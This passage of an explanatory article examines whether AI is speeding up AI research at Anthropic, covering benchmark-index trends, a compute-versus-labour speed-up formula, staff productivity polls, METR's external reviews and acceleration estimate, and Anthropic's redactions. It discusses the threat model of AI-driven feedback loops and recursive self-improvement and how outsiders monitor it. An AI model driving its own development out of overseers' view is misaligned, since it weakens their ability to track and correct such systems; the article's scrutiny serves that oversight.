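| Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | November 2025 to June 2026 | 23.9 |

By this rough calculation, Anthropic's public models began improving about 1.8 times as fast, while the frontier as a whole kept its pace. Opus 4.5 scored 3.8 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and Fable 5 set the record. Anthropic gained 12.9 points from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5, including the 3.8 it needed to catch up with Google. Without those 3.8 points, the gain would have been about 17 points a year. Todd suggested in the spring that Anthropic might simply be catching up, and these scores support him for the period up to June.

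In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the best model OpenAI had released by then, so catching up can't explain its score. Even so, the record fell well short of what a doubling of the field's pace would have produced. If the frontier had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier pace, it would have reached about 182 by the day Fable 5.2 came out, compared with about 168 at the earlier pace.

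The two indices also use different tests. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, while mathematics has more influence on the upper end of Epoch's. He watches Anthropic's more closely because he thinks agentic coding matters most for speeding up AI research. That is reasonable, since the aim here is to detect AI that helps build AI. But Anthropic may be measuring progress on the skills it trains hardest, with tests it wrote or chose itself.

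### How much of the rise is due to AI

Neither index can show why the scores rise. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic attributed the jump to its researchers' work rather than to help from AI, but gave no details.

Extra computing power could also explain the jump. Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model about five times as large. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that five times as much training compute would raise the score by about 6.4 ECI points. Mythos Preview exceeded Anthropic's trend by 5.8 points. The comparison is rough, because price is a poor guide to training compute and the two figures use different scales, but it shows that an unusually large training run could have produced the whole jump. Todd thought this, or chance and catching up, more likely than a feedback loop.

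Anthropic's case against a feedback loop also relied on arithmetic. Making researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same factor, because research also needs computing power for experiments and training. A simple way to write this is:

overall speed-up = (productivity gain)ᵃ

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much progress depends on people's work rather than on compute. Todd puts a productivity gain of 1.6 together with an overall speed-up of about 1.2, which implies an a of 0.39. Anthropic estimated that doubling its pace would take a productivity gain of about 40, which implies an a of only 0.19. The gap between those two assumptions is larger than it looks:

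| Productivity gain | Where the figure comes from | Overall speed-up if a = 0.39 | If a = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, on Mythos Preview | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff, on Mythos Preview | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, on an internal model in October 2026 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Needed for a doubling | | about 6 times | about 40 times |

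A sixfold gain would be enough to double the pace under Todd's assumption, but even a twelvefold gain would not be enough under Anthropic's. The speed-ups in the table compare research with and without AI, so they are larger than the change since 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat.

The staff figures are the weakest part. They come from informal Slack polls, and METR had earlier found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the October answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

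Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried a less subjective approach. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but in every economic model he tried, coding tools alone more than doubled productivity. This assumes that the code is no more verbose than before and that each line is as valuable. He presents the estimate as his own opinion, and colleagues at METR disagree with it. A doubling of productivity would imply an overall speed-up of only 1.1 to 1.3 times under the two assumptions above.

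### METR's reviews

METR has examined Anthropic's claims from the inside, and its view changed during 2026.

METR's first review, in May, concerned Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It thought the evidence in the report was inadequate. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

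One of METR's objections bears directly on the index. The February report concentrated on whether AI could fully automate research, but METR replied that AI might speed up research substantially well before that. It asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report drew on Anthropic's unpublished internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

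METR then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published two documents on 5 November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

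The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concerns the acceleration itself. Its main measurement, as quoted in The Indian Express, is that scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a passage in which METR compares the past year's progress to that of the two years before it.

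METR believes Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but Infobae reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It makes sense that this range is wider than the interval around 1.9, because that interval can't cover every doubt about what the benchmarks measure. The comparison period begins around Epoch's 2024 breakpoint, so METR is describing a second acceleration on top of the first.

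METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. That is evidence against large training runs as the explanation for the year as a whole, though one could still have helped Mythos Preview. METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. If it means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic's pace without AI would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level, instead of 1.9 times.

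Most of the help comes from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR expects that models working entirely on their own will soon contribute more. It saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in this finding, because its understanding of those limits changed several times during the assessment.

Infobae also lists reasons METR might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. Public scores for Claude models give some support to the idea that this earlier progress was slow. In the other direction, further automation of research could already be speeding up progress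 beyond what the scores show.

Reactions differed mainly in how far people extrapolated the result. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes, concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. thezvi goes further and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The assessment gives that forecast little support, because a pace that doubled over one year could keep rising or could have settled at a new level, as the public frontier's pace seems to have done after 2024.

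### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR's conclusion therefore depended heavily on judgement, which readers have to trust without seeing the removed evidence.

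Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following weeks.

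That is a fair reason to withhold research methods, but a weaker reason to withhold scores. If Anthropic published a table of results with the benchmark names anonymized, outsiders could refit its index, move the break date, remove one group of tests at a time, and check whether the ratio still held. They could do this without learning how Anthropic trains its models.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when the assessment came out, and rapid progress may attract investors even as it alarms regulators. NDTV reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. This independence makes METR's finding more credible than a claim in a system card, but METR had to work with the data that Anthropic supplied.

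Outsiders have even less evidence about other developers, since METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Anyone can follow those developers' public models on Epoch's index, but an acceleration inside one company would show up there only after it released the models, and only if they scored higher than everyone else's.
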